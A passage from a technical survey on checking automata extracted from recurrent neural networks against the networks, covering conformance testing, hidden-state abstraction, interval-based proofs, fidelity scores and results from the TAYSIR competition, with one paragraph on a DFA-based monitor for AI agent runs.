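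Walks of five symbols find a disagreement in about one test in 20. Purely random words of nine symbols, the longest these tests can be, do slightly better, at about one in 14. Random words easily reach every state of such a small automaton, and the random-W method uses a quarter of its tests on state E, where no disagreement can occur in this example.

Building tests from the automaton's structure helps when random words rarely reach one of its states. Suppose a hypothesis for balanced parentheses tracks nesting to depth five and rejects every word that goes deeper. It has seven states, one for each depth from zero to five and one for rejected words. If all 28 symbols are equally likely, only about one in 1,700 random 20-symbol words contains the five opening brackets needed to reach depth five. The random-W method, by contrast, starts one test in seven from the depth-five state.

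The transition-focus method builds a test one symbol at a time while following the hypothesis. With probability p, it picks a symbol that keeps the hypothesis in its current state; otherwise, it picks one that changes the state. After every symbol, it compares the network's output with the hypothesis's. At p = 0.2, about four fifths of the symbols change the state. In a hypothesis for balanced parentheses, only brackets do this, so a 20-symbol test contains about 16 brackets unless it enters the rejecting state, which no symbol leads out of. A uniformly random word of the same length contains between one and two brackets on average.

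This setting relies on knowing that letters should not matter in the task. It helps find errors in counting brackets but makes long runs of letters rare, which makes errors that depend on them harder to find. The structure of the hypothesis also gives little guidance early on. The first hypothesis for Tomita 3 has a single state, so a random-W test of it is just a random word.

### Benchmark comparisons

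Most comparisons of these methods use models of software and communication protocols. Aichernig, Tappler and Wallner (2023) benchmarked combinations of learning and testing algorithms, and stress that the number of tests needed depends heavily on both. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021), which introduced the learning algorithm L#, found that almost all the learners it compared made a similar number of equivalence queries. It also cites earlier experiments in which the testing phase largely determined the total effort.

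Kruger and colleagues compared a randomised version of the HSI family, called Hybrid-ADS, with a mixture of test suites. The mixture combines the full alphabet with three ways of restricting it, and gradually gives more weight to the suites that have found counterexamples. They tried both on 23 models of components from ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines. The models had 25 to 289 states and 10 to 177 inputs, and each run was limited to 100 million symbols.

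The mixture learned 12 of the models in at least 80% of its 50 runs, while Hybrid-ADS on its own did so for only three. On 38 protocol models the mixture was slightly better, and on 27 randomly generated models the two performed about equally. The gain therefore seems to come from regularities in engineered systems, such as the roughly 100 inputs of one ASML model that always lead to the same dead end. A trained network may have different regularities, or none that a tester can use.

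Another approach, mutation testing, makes small changes to the hypothesis and looks for words that distinguish the altered versions from the original. Kruger and colleagues note that it performs well on models with fewer than 100 states but takes too much computation on large ones.

Kruger and colleagues compared two methods that both use the hypothesis, so their experiment does not show whether guided tests are better than purely random ones. Vaandrager and Melse cite an experiment by Felix Hübner and colleagues that does. Hübner's team planted errors in programs for a train-speed monitor and an airbag controller. Test suites from the W and Wp methods were significantly better at finding these errors than conventional random testing, even when the faulty program lay outside the domain for which the suites were complete.

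Practical limits weaken the guarantees even for ordinary software. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) examines a method that checks for violations of required properties while learning a model. In one group of experiments, several runs would have taken at least an hour each, so the researchers allowed at most a million test words per check. They acknowledge that such a limit can leave a model incomplete and a bug undetected.

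### No known k and no fixed distribution

The completeness theorem is of little direct use for a neural network because nobody knows a suitable k. Vaandrager and Melse make the same criticism for ordinary software, where each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Even a tiny network with ten on-or-off hidden units can have 1,024 states. For a five-state hypothesis, a safe k would then be 1,019, and the number of middle parts would have more than 300 digits. Vaandrager and Melse's domain can include an automaton with 1,024 states once k reaches 8, but only if every state is within eight steps of a state that an access word reaches. If the network's language is not regular, no finite automaton matches it exactly, so no finite k is large enough for the traditional theorem.

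A suite can still find an error when k is far too small for the guarantee. Suppose the network in the parentheses example tracks nesting correctly to depth eleven, so its automaton has six more states than the hypothesis. With k = 1, the suite contains a word of six opening brackets followed by six closing ones, which the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. L* can use this word to improve the hypothesis, and the next suite starts from the new states. The learner can therefore discover the extra states a few at a time, and the user doesn't need to know in advance how many there are.

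Guided tests also lose the usual PAC guarantee, which requires a fixed sampling distribution. The random-W method's distribution changes with the hypothesis, because the access words and suffixes do. If the tester draws 530 independent words from the distribution for one hypothesis and finds no disagreement, the calculation from the previous section still limits the probability of disagreement on such words to 1%, with the same confidence. But the hypothesis determines that distribution, and the result does not limit the probability of disagreement on the words the network will receive in use.

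Defenders of guided testing can reply that a single word on which the automaton and the network disagree proves that they differ, whatever the value of k and however the tester found the word. Muškardin and colleagues found such counterexamples to some automata that other extraction methods had accepted. But if a guided search finds no counterexample, its user has neither a proof of equivalence nor a bound on the error in use.

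A tester can recover the bound by using both methods. The tester runs the guided tests first and passes any counterexamples to L*. When the guided tests stop finding any, the tester draws a fresh sample from the fixed distribution and applies the PAC test, with a sample size that depends on how many PAC tests have come before. The bound then holds in full, as it does for any other learner. At ε = δ = 0.01, this requires 530 additional words if the hypothesis passes the first PAC test.

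## The case for looking inside the network or proving the match

Random sampling and conformance testing use only the network's outputs and ignore the information in its hidden states. If two words lead to exactly the same hidden state, the network gives the same output for both after every possible continuation, which a black-box tester can only check one continuation at a time. Different words rarely produce identical hidden states, but the hidden states of a network trained on a regular language tend to form clusters that resemble the states of a DFA. Anyone with access to the network's internals can use these clusters to decide which words to test.

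### A second automaton from the hidden states

Weiss and colleagues introduced a check of this kind in 2018. It divides the space of hidden states into regions and treats each region as one state of a second automaton, called the abstraction. To find the abstraction's transitions, a program runs the network from the empty word, one symbol at a time. The first hidden state to fall in a region represents the whole region. The region accepts if the network accepts in that hidden state, and its transitions lead to the regions that the network enters from there. The program stops following a run when it enters a region that already has a representative, so the exploration ends even though there are infinitely many words.

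Omlin and Giles used the same construction in 1996 but fixed the regions in advance. Weiss and colleagues start with a single region and divide it only when a conflict shows that it is too coarse.

While it builds the abstraction, the program follows the same words through the hypothesis and notes which hypothesis state goes with each region. Since no two states of an L* hypothesis are equivalent, each region must correspond to exactly one hypothesis state if the abstraction and the hypothesis recognise the same language. The program looks for two signs that this is not so:

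- **The network and the hypothesis give different outputs on the current word.** The program returns the word to L* as a counterexample.
- **Two words u and v lead to the same region but to different hypothesis states.** Some suffix s distinguishes those two states, so the hypothesis gives different outputs on us and vs, while the abstraction gives the same output on both. The program runs the network on the two extended words. If the hypothesis is wrong about either, that word is a counterexample. If it is right about both, the region wrongly combines u and v, so the program splits it and explores again.

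The program splits a region by fitting a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves the widest margin it can between the examples on either side of its boundary. Only the region in conflict changes, so each split adds exactly one state to the abstraction. The program keeps the partition for the next equivalence query.

Suppose a network has learned Tomita 3 exactly, and the hypothesis is the four-state automaton that wrongly accepts 10010. At first, the empty word and 1 are in the same region, but the hypothesis puts them in states A and B, which the suffix 0 distinguishes. The network accepts 0 and rejects 10, as the hypothesis predicts, so the program splits the region. Suppose that after further splits each of the five true states has its own region. The word 100 then takes the network to D's region and the hypothesis to B. Another 1 leaves the network in D's region but moves the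 hypothesis to A. The suffix 0 distinguishes A from B, so the program runs the network on 1000 and 10010. The network rejects both words, and the program gives 10010 to L* as a counterexample.

### True counterexamples but no proof of a match

The program runs the network on every word before returning it as a counterexample, so a poor partition can waste time but cannot give L* a false counterexample. Every state of the extracted automaton therefore reflects a real difference in the network's outputs, and a large automaton is a sign that the network's behaviour is complicated.

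An accepted hypothesis has no such guarantee, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge. A single hidden state represents each region, and the program does not check whether the region's other hidden states behave the same way. In the Tomita 3 example, a coarser partition could put the hidden states for 1 and 100 in one region. The hypothesis also puts these two words in one state, so no conflict arises and the program does not explore past 100. The abstraction is then identical to the four-state hypothesis, so the check accepts the hypothesis. In one of the team's 54 experiments on random languages, the check accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly, and guided testing later exposed other failures.

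The risk is greatest at the beginning, when there is only one region. A hypothesis with one state cannot then produce a conflict between regions, so two measures keep the program from accepting it too easily. The first is to test extra words at every query, either one that the network accepts and one that it rejects, or 100 random words of up to ten symbols. In the Tomita 3 example, 100 such words have about a 95% chance of showing that the four-state hypothesis is wrong. The second is to make the first split much finer than the rest. The program finds the ten dimensions in which the conflicting hidden states differ most and cuts the space in two along each, which gives up to 1,024 regions.

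The method depends heavily on these measures. In the extended 2022 version of their paper, Weiss and colleagues repeated one set of extractions with no random words and a first split along only one dimension. Average agreement with the networks, previously at least 88%, fell to between 54% and 75%, and in most settings L* received almost no counterexamples. They removed both measures at once, so the experiment does not show how much of the success came from the finer partition and how much from ordinary random testing.

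### Experiments on regular languages and brackets

With both measures in place, Weiss and colleagues trained a network on each of the seven Tomita languages, which are small, and recovered the correct automaton in under a second each time. Random sampling alone also recovered all seven but took about ten seconds per language, mostly because it had to draw many words before accepting a hypothesis.

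They then generated 30 random DFAs with five or ten states, trained six networks on each, and allowed 30 seconds per extraction. The 180 networks formed 18 groups of ten, and the networks in each group had the same architecture and target size. In the 14 groups whose networks averaged 100% on their own test sets, the extracted automata also averaged 100% agreement with the networks, even on random words of 1,000 symbols. The two groups with the worst-trained networks had ten-state targets, but their automata averaged 68 and 76 states and agreed with the networks on 88% to 97% of words.

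Fixing the regions in advance worked much worse. Cutting every dimension in half gives 2^50 regions even for the smallest of these networks. After 500 seconds, some extractions had produced automata with about 100,000 states that were still missing transitions.

Looking inside the network had a much clearer advantage over random testing on balanced parentheses than on the Tomita languages. Weiss and colleagues gave each method 400 seconds to extract automata from a GRU and an LSTM. The random tester tried up to 1,000 words of each length, starting with the shortest.

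| Network | Source of counterexamples | Counterexamples found | Greatest nesting depth handled correctly | Agreement with the network on its training words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | hidden states | 10 | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random words | 2 | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | hidden states | 9 | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random words | 3 | 3 | 94.19% |

The hidden-state check found each counterexample in 14 seconds or less, and most were as simple as possible, such as (()) followed by ((())). The random tester took almost four minutes to find its third counterexample for the LSTM, a word of 24 symbols, mostly letters. But this tester chose each of the 28 symbols with equal probability, so it rarely produced nested brackets. The comparison doesn't show how the hidden-state check would compare with a tester that chose brackets more often.

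For the email network that accepted 25.net despite its perfect test score, the check found seven counterexamples, each in about eight seconds or less. They included three words that the network wrongly accepted: 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net. In 400 seconds, the random tester found no counterexample beyond the one valid address that the researchers had supplied. However, the extraction itself failed, as its last automaton had 134 states and its accuracy on the training words was close to chance.

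Short counterexamples matter because L* slows down as they get longer. Weiss and colleagues showed this with a network trained to predict the next symbol in sequences with three kinds of brackets. They turned it into an acceptor by rejecting any word containing a symbol that the network gave too low a probability. The hidden-state check supplied short counterexamples, most of which added one new way of nesting brackets. The 24th hypothesis had 26 states and the next had 47, because the network accepted incorrect sequences such as [([a]]). When the researchers instead drew test words from the network's predictions, the first counterexample had 57 symbols, and L* did not finish processing it within 400 seconds.

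For badly trained networks, L* itself takes most of the time. In experiments on networks with average test accuracies of 74% to 79%, an equivalence query took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but each extraction with a 1,000-second limit took at least 314 seconds to build a single hypothesis. The last hypotheses agreed with the networks on 76% to 90% of words, but the abstractions agreed on only 61% to 70%, so the abstraction is more useful for finding counterexamples than for modelling the network.

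### A simpler way to split regions

Wickramasinghe and colleagues replace the support vector machine with a flat boundary, or hyperplane, halfway between two conflicting hidden states. If these are h₁ and h₂, the program calculates

z = h₂ − h₁ and m = (h₁ + h₂)/2.

A hidden state x goes on the side of whichever of h₁ and h₂ is nearer, which is h₂ if z · (x − m) is positive and h₁ otherwise. The calculation takes a few vector operations and needs no training.

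Their program compares the hypothesis with the partition one word at a time, in order. It stops when the words are more than five symbols longer than the last counterexample, when more than ten splits have produced no counterexample, or after ten seconds. The researchers tested it on 27 regular languages, including the Tomita languages, using networks with 16 hidden units. The automaton agreed with the network on 100% of test words for 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs. On Tomita 5, both networks classified only 83% of words correctly, but the extracted automata reproduced their outputs on every test word, including the mistakes.

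The worst result was 68% agreement, for an LSTM trained on words whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. The smallest DFA for this language has 32 states, and the program had reached only 28 when time ran out. Hyperplanes were significantly faster than support vector machines for both types of network, although the difference was smaller for GRUs. Starting from clusters of hidden states instead of a single region reduced the number of splits, but computing the clusters took as much time as this saved.

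The test words included every word of up to 15 symbols for two-symbol alphabets and up to ten for three-symbol alphabets. That is strong evidence of agreement on short words. But a two-symbol alphabet has only about 65,500 such words, and running such a small network on all of them would provide the same assurance without looking at its hidden states. For longer words, Wickramasinghe and colleagues argue that further counterexamples are unlikely once their stopping rules apply, but they give no bound on the error.

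### Proof by intervals

A partition of the hidden states into regions could prove a match if all reachable hidden states in each region gave the same output and moved to the same region on each symbol. The checks described so far establish this only for the hidden states they visit. Two papers from November 2026 describe attempts to prove agreement on all inputs, using networks designed to make such a proof possible.

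In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) train networks to answer questions about families and graphs, such as whether a person has a father. They extract a logical formula instead of an automaton. The input can contain any finite number of people or vertices, so no test can cover every case, as with words of unlimited length.

The extractor runs the network on intervals instead of single numbers. It divides all permitted inputs into cases, each with a logical condition and an interval for every number in the network's state. At each operation, it calculates the smallest and largest possible results and rounds them outwards, so the true value lies between them. If the final interval contains no negative numbers, the network outputs yes for every input in that case. If it contains only negative numbers, the network outputs no for every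 input. If it contains both negative and non-negative numbers, the case is undecided and the extraction fails.

For one network trained on the father question, there are only two cases to check, because the part that detects fathers outputs 0 if the person has no father in the data and about 0.482 otherwise. Without a father, the network's final value lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354, so the answer is no. With a father, it lies between 15.3924 and 15.3925, so the answer is yes. The network therefore matches the formula "x has a father" for families of every size.

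The network's design keeps the number of cases finite. After each round of calculation, the network replaces every component of its state with +1 or −1. It combines information about different objects by taking a maximum or by adding contributions up to a cap of 8. Each contributing object adds about 0.482 to the sum, so 17 objects reach the cap, and the extractor can treat any larger number of objects as the same case.

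Hara and Watanabe accepted a network only if they could also prove that its formula was equivalent to the intended rule. They succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts on their ten main tasks and in 22 of 40 on four auxiliary tasks. In 18 of the 44 failures, the network had the wrong rule. In the other 26, the extractor produced a formula, but the comparison program could not determine whether it was equivalent to the intended rule.

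Those undecided cases show what tests can miss. Twelve of the 26 networks made no errors on any validation or test input, but the formulas extracted from two of them contained an unwanted condition. These two networks were supposed to recognise vertices with exactly one or exactly two outgoing edges. They also required the graph to contain at least one vertex that was not red. The researchers confirmed the mistake by constructing graphs in which every vertex was red.

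In a separate experiment, Hara and Watanabe compared an exact check with a test on eight fixed graphs. When they fed counterexamples back into training, the test accepted all ten networks trained to reverse the edges of a graph, although two had learned the wrong rule. The exact check accepted eight, all of them correct.

The proofs apply to the network's saved weights under exact real arithmetic. Ordinary hardware rounds its results, and Hara and Watanabe have not bounded the effect of that rounding. They also had to train the networks with the proof in mind, by removing connections and penalising values close to a decision threshold.

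### Bounds on a soft state

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies networks that do arithmetic on an unlimited grid. At each step, the network reads a symbol, replaces it with another and moves to a neighbouring cell. The extracted model is a finite-state machine that chooses the same kinds of action.

In one design, the hidden state is a probability distribution over d states. Each input symbol has a matrix, and each column gives the probabilities of moving from one state to each of the d states. Further training pushes the largest entry in each column towards one and the rest towards zero. Selecting the largest entry in every column then produces a discrete machine.

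The discrete machine is always in exactly one state, q, while the network's state h still gives a little probability to other states. The leakage is the sum of the absolute differences between the components of h and those of e_q, the vector with a one for q and zeros elsewhere. For example, if h gives q a probability of 0.75 and the other states a total of 0.25, the leakage is 0.5.

Suppose the leakage never exceeds ε. Let μ be the smallest margin by which the machine's chosen action beats any alternative when the state is exactly e_q. The entries of the output matrices lie between zero and one, so leakage can reduce this margin by at most ε. If rounding can change each action's score by at most ρ, it can reduce the margin by another 2ρ. The network therefore chooses the same action as the machine if

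ε + 2ρ < μ.

If the network and the automaton take the same action, the grid ends up in the same state for both, so they read the same symbol at the next step. By induction, they agree throughout a run of any length. When the output probabilities are close to zero and one, μ is close to one, and the condition can hold even with substantial leakage.

It is hard to show that one value of ε holds for all inputs and at every step. After the additional training, the largest entry in every column exceeded 1 − 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the binary arithmetic networks. If the remaining probability went to wrong states at every step, the probability of the correct state could fall below one half after about 5.8 million steps, and adding two 5,000-digit numbers can take 50 million. Later steps may correct the drift instead of adding to it, but these figures don't guarantee that.

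Papazov and colleagues therefore treat the uniform leakage bound as an assumption. They proved that eight extracted machines exactly match the intended algorithms on inputs of any length. For one binary addition machine, the proof combines 50 checks of individual transitions with an induction over the whole calculation. These proofs extend to the networks only if the leakage bound holds.

Five of the eight machines came from a different extraction method, which groups nearby hidden states from sample runs into discrete states. Here the assumption is that more runs would not change the resulting graph. In one example, the graph stopped changing after 23 runs, which supports the assumption but does not prove it. No general test length could settle the question either, because comparing two machines on an unlimited grid is undecidable.

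### Why ordinary networks do not qualify

An LSTM or GRU trained in the usual way meets neither set of conditions. It does not reset its hidden state to +1 or −1 after each symbol, so an interval method must carry the uncertainty from each step into the next. Words can be arbitrarily long, and over a long word the intervals can become too wide to determine the output. The hidden state is also not a probability distribution over a known set of states. Ordinary training does not keep it close to a finite set of points or keep outputs away from the decision threshold.

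A particular trained network might still have these properties. Proving it would require finding a finite set of regions that contains every reachable hidden state, and showing that each symbol maps each region into a single region. No such set exists if the network counts brackets without limit, because no DFA can match that network.

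## The case for a fidelity score on realistic inputs

Many people who extract an automaton don't need it to match the network on every possible word. A company that replaces a slow network with a faster automaton needs the two to agree on the inputs its customers send. On this view, the right check is to collect realistic inputs that weren't used in the extraction, run both models on them and report how often their outputs agree, which is the fidelity score. The score is also useful when no DFA matches the network exactly, because it measures how close the automaton comes, whereas an equivalence query only returns another counterexample.

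*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such application, a system for monitoring AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks such as changing a customer's order. The system assigns each step to one of 16 or 32 event types, so a run becomes a word. After each event, a GRU estimates how likely the run is to fail soon. Huang and colleagues also build a DFA over the same events, typically with 5 to 32 states, and give each state a risk of failure. An operator can then trace a failed run through the DFA to see where it diverged from a successful one. Most sequences of events never occur in practice, so they compare the DFA with the GRU on a tenth of the recorded runs, held back for testing.

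They also search the DFA for paths that break rules, such as a ban on cancelling an order that is no longer pending. The DFA can combine steps in ways that no real run did, so they confirm each violation in the original record before counting it. They found violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. If people check an automaton's findings this way, its errors may cause them to miss a problem but not to report a false one.

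### Scores for networks that accept or reject

Each test word falls into one of four groups, whose sizes are a, b, c and d:

| | Automaton accepts | Automaton rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Network accepts** | a | b |
| **Network rejects** | c | d |

With n words in total, the common scores are:

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | (a + d)/n | share of words with the same output |
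| Error rate | (b + c)/n | share of words with different outputs |
| Recall | a/(a + b) | share of the network's acceptances that the automaton reproduces |
| Precision | a/(a + c) | share of the automaton's acceptances that the network shares |
| F1 | 2a/(2a + b + c) | harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Balanced agreement | ½[a/(a + b) + d/(c + d)] | average of the agreement on words the network accepts and on words it rejects |

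Huang and colleagues treat a warning as an acceptance. The DFA repeated 71% to 98% of the GRU's warnings, depending on the benchmark and on how far ahead the models had to predict. Its precision, the share of its own warnings that the GRU also gave, was 64% to 88% on three benchmarks but 37% to 76% on the fourth, WebArena, which tests agents on websites. A single agreement figure would not separate the DFA's extra warnings from the ones it missed.

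A tester can also compute agreement on every word up to some length instead of on a sample. The four-state hypothesis for Tomita 3, which makes its first error at five symbols, scores 98.4% on all words of up to five symbols and 97.6% (124 of 127) on all words of up to six. In *Tensorized Automata*, Balakrishnan, Trivedi and Chaudhuri (2026) count agreement on all words of up to six symbols for machines that a neural network helps to construct. They acknowledge that this alone does not establish equivalence.

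If two DFAs with m and n states differ at all, they differ on some word of at most m + n − 2 symbols. Checking every word of up to six symbols is therefore enough when the two have at most eight states between them. Some of the tasks that Balakrishnan and colleagues study have smallest DFAs of 33 to 128 states. When the second machine is a network, n is unknown, and conformance testing has the same difficulty with k.

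### How imbalance inflates agreement

Suppose a network has learned Tomita 1 perfectly, so it accepts only words made up entirely of 1s. A tester picks a length from 4 to 20, with each length equally likely, and then picks each symbol at random. A word of length ℓ contains only 1s with probability 1/2^ℓ. Averaging over the 17 lengths gives

(1/17)(1/2⁴ + 1/2⁵ + … + 1/2²⁰) ≈ 0.0074.

The network therefore rejects about 99.3% of the test words, and a one-state DFA that rejects everything agrees with it on all of those. Balanced agreement reveals the DFA's failure because it averages the agreement rate on words the network accepts, which is 0%, with the rate on words it rejects, which is 100%. The result is 50%, the same as for any constant answer.

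One DFA accepts every word of 1s, but also every word that is all 1s except for a final 0. This DFA and the one that rejects everything each get exactly one word wrong at each length, so they have identical agreement.

| Automaton | Agreement | Recall | Precision | F1 | Balanced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 99.3% | 0% | undefined | 0% | 50% |
| Also accepts a final 0 | 99.3% | 100% | 50% | 67% | 99.6% |

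Balanced agreement hardly changes for the second DFA, because its mistakes are a tiny share of the many words that the network rejects. Its precision is only one half, because the network rejects half of the words this DFA accepts. Precision is therefore the more useful score for a user who worries about wrongly accepted words, and recall for one who worries about missed words. Both scores need enough accepted words in the test set, and a sample of 1,000 words from this distribution contains only about seven.

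Benchmark designers can avoid the problem by choosing the words differently. For *MLRegTest*, a collection of 1,800 regular languages, Van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2023) sample words inside and outside each language separately, in equal numbers. In half of their test sets, each word in the language is paired with a word outside it that differs by a single edit. They argue that plain accuracy is a suitable measure because the classes are balanced. But a balanced test set doesn't reflect how often each kind of word occurs in use, which was the reason for choosing realistic inputs.

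### Fidelity and accuracy

How closely an automaton can match the network depends partly on how accurate each of them is at the original task. Let the network's accuracy be α and the automaton's β on the same test words. With only two possible outputs, they disagree exactly where one is right and the other wrong, so

|α + β − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |α − β|.

A network and an automaton that are both 90% accurate on a test set may agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of its words. They must agree on every word if both are 100% accurate, a case that *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* calls trivial. If the network is perfect, fidelity on the test set equals the automaton's accuracy, so it adds no information.

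An automaton can also score high and still be wrong. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) build a tree from sample words and merge states whose hidden vectors are similar, a method described in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*. On Tomita 7, they got close to 100% accuracy in every run, but the exactly correct DFA in only three out of five. *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* found that L* and an older clustering method had similar accuracies on the Tomita languages. Yet some of the automata L* extracted for Tomita 5 had more than 200 states, although the language needs only four. The extra states may reflect real quirks of the network that the test words seldom trigger.

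### The TAYSIR competition

Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023) ran the main public contest in this field in spring 2023 and describe it in *TAYSIR Competition*. They gave entrants 11 classifiers and 10 language models and asked for simpler models of them. The networks included simple recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs and transformers. Entrants could inspect each network and its validation data, but not the test words. More than 40 teams registered, and seven submitted over 700 models in total.

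The organisers scored each entry by

½ (error × C) + ¼ (memory ratio) + ¼ (time ratio),

where a lower score was better. The error compares the entry's outputs with the network's, even for tasks where the organisers knew the correct answers. For classifiers it is the error rate, and C is 1. The two ratios divide the entry's memory use and computing time by the network's.

Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig won overall (*Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, 2023). They used L* and another active learning algorithm, KV, with guided testing, and added the validation words as further tests. KV adds about one state per round, which made it easy to stop early on networks that did not behave like a DFA. A team from Universidad ORT Uruguay came second, using active learning with a PAC test and limits on running time (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, *Results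 of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition*, 2023).

| Classifier | Network's accuracy on its task | Winners' error rate | Uruguayan team's error rate | States (winners / Uruguayan team) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 7.5% | 8.4% | 7,708 / 38,400 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0 | 0 | 8 / 9 |
| 3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 9 / 10 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0 | 0 | 5 / 5 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 5 / 6 |
| 6 | 99.7% | 0.002% | 0.001% | 18 / 2 |
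| 7 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 2 / 2 |
| 8 | 73.0% | 32.68% | 32.70% | not given / 1 |
| 9 | 63.9% | 0.7% | 3.1% | about 200 / 33,700 |
| 10 | 64.7% | 1.5% | 5.2% | about 1,500 / 18,300 |
| 11 | 59.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | about 500 / 16,000 |

On classifier 1, the winners, Muškardin and colleagues, had an error rate of 7.5%, and Mayr and colleagues had 8.4%. The organisers list these rates as fractions, 0.07503 and 0.08441. Mayr and colleagues also report a fraction, 8.44E-02, but Muškardin and colleagues report 0.075%. The percent sign is a mistake, and it makes the two teams' results appear to differ by a factor of a hundred. Muškardin and colleagues make the same mistake for classifiers 9, 10 and 11. Their figure of 0.0002% for classifier 6 is wrong with or without the percent sign, because the organisers' figure is 0.00002, or 0.002%.

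The last three rows show how much fidelity and accuracy can differ. Network 9 is only 64% accurate on its task, yet the winners' automaton reproduces 99.3% of its outputs. On these three networks, the winners' automata also had lower error rates than the Uruguayan team's and were far smaller.

The ranking is a poor guide to fidelity. On classifier 2, a third team's model disagreed with the network on 0.001% of the words and still ranked above two entries that made no errors, because it used 89 mebibytes of memory instead of about 120. It could have disagreed on 4.5% of the words and still come first. Much of that memory was not used by the extracted models, since even a program that always returned the same answer needed about 120 megabytes in the organisers' setup.

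Classifier 1 shows why a fidelity score should be measured on inputs that are new to the learner. The winners' 7,708-state automaton agreed with the network on all 10,000 validation words, which the team had also used as tests during learning, but disagreed with it on 7.5% of the hidden words.

### Two states or eighteen

Network 6 is an LSTM with an alphabet of 64 symbols. Mayr and colleagues' extraction took 46 seconds, and their first hypothesis, which had two states, passed a PAC test on random words of exactly 22 symbols. Muškardin and colleagues found 18 states in the same network with little testing.

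The organisers' error rates for the first seven classifiers are all multiples of 0.00001, which is consistent with a test set of 100,000 words, the size of the largest sets in *MLRegTest*. If the test set was that size, the two-state automaton disagreed with the network on one word and the 18-state automaton on two, so the two automata agree with each other on at least 99,997 words. By this measure they are practically the same model, and the smaller one is slightly better.

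Muškardin and colleagues then tested their 18-state automaton more thoroughly and found many counterexamples. The hypothesis grew substantially as L* processed them. They suspect that the network was trained on a regular language but does not follow it on every word. Similarly, an eight-state automaton for classifier 2 made no errors on the hidden words, but a stronger tester led to one with ten states.

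If the network will only ever receive words like those in the test set, the two-state automaton is an excellent replacement and the counterexamples matter little. This condition can be easy to miss. The test sets in *MLRegTest*, for example, contain no words shorter than 20 symbols, so the fidelity score doesn't measure agreement on shorter words. A proof about all words that relies on the two-state automaton may not hold for the network, because the counterexamples show that the two disagree on some words.

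### When a constant answer does well

Network 8 classifies proteins as enzymes or other proteins. Mayr and colleagues found that their automata became larger and less faithful the longer they ran the learner, so they submitted an automaton that rejects every sequence. It was their best entry. Muškardin and colleagues also found no meaningful structure in the network. The error rates are consistent with a test set of 4,774 sequences, on which the automaton that rejects everything disagreed with the network 1,561 times and the winners' automaton 1,560 times. Both therefore agreed with the network on about 67% of the sequences, but the balanced agreement of the automaton that rejects everything is 50%.

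The imbalance is greater for network 9. The error rates of a third team and the organisers' baseline, a simple clustering method, add up to exactly 1, as they would if one model always accepted and the other always rejected. If so, the network gives its rarer output for only 175 of the 2,411 test words, and a model that always gave the more common output would match it on 92.7% of them. The winners' automaton disagreed with the network on 18 words and the Uruguayan team's on 74, so both captured some of how the network distinguishes words.

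The Uruguayan result for network 10 is harder to judge. Two other entries both have an error rate of 6.8%, or 164 words, which again suggests that they gave every word the same answer. The Uruguayan automaton disagreed with the network on 126 words, despite having about 18,300 states. Its balanced agreement is 62% if all of these are among the 164 words with the rarer output, and 97% if none are. The published error rate is consistent with either figure, but the four counts a, b, c and d would give the actual one.

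### Networks that output probabilities

For a language model, the competition compared the probabilities that the network and the extracted model give to whole words. If these are P(w) and Q(w), the mean squared error over n test words is

MSE = (1/n) Σ (P(wᵢ) − Q(wᵢ))².

Muškardin and colleagues turned the range of probabilities into a finite set of outputs. They sorted the values that the network gave on the validation words, divided them into groups of equal size and let each state of the automaton output one group. Suppose six validation words have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Three groups of two have averages of 0.15, 0.45 and 0.85. If the network gives another word a probability of 0.35, the nearest average is 0.45, so the automaton should predict 0.45, with a squared error of 0.01. In the competition, the team used between 10 and 200 groups and had the best score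 on nine of the ten language models.

Mean squared error is a weak test when the probabilities are small. A word of 20 symbols with probability 1/10 each has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If an extracted model gives a word a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the network gives it 10⁻¹², the model is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but the squared error is only about 10⁻¹⁸. TAYSIR's *User Manual* (2023) multiplies the squared error by a million, which raises it only to about 10⁻¹².

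For example, both teams scored an error of zero to seven decimal places on language models 7 and 9, which the organisers trained on biological sequences. The Uruguayan automaton for model 7 had only five states and, like all the team's entries for language models, had failed its own PAC test. An entry that gave every word a probability of zero would probably have scored just as well. Comparing the logarithms of the probabilities would reveal errors of this kind, because a factor of a thousand produces the same difference in logarithms whether the word is common or rare.

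### How recent papers report fidelity

In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) extract automata whose transitions carry intervals of numbers, so the automata can also model networks that read real numbers instead of symbols. They report a fidelity of 100 for all seven Tomita languages and for seven numerical versions of them. These results replace those in an earlier version, which were affected by programming errors.

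The printed formula adds up |R(xᵢ) − A(xᵢ)|, where R and A are the outputs of the network and the automaton. That sum counts disagreements, so the reported fidelity of 100 is presumably the percentage of agreement. For Tomita 6, the network's accuracy is 99.89%. If both figures come from the same words, the automaton must make all of the network's mistakes, which would be surprising with only three states. A simpler explanation is that the figures come from different words or that the fidelity is rounded.

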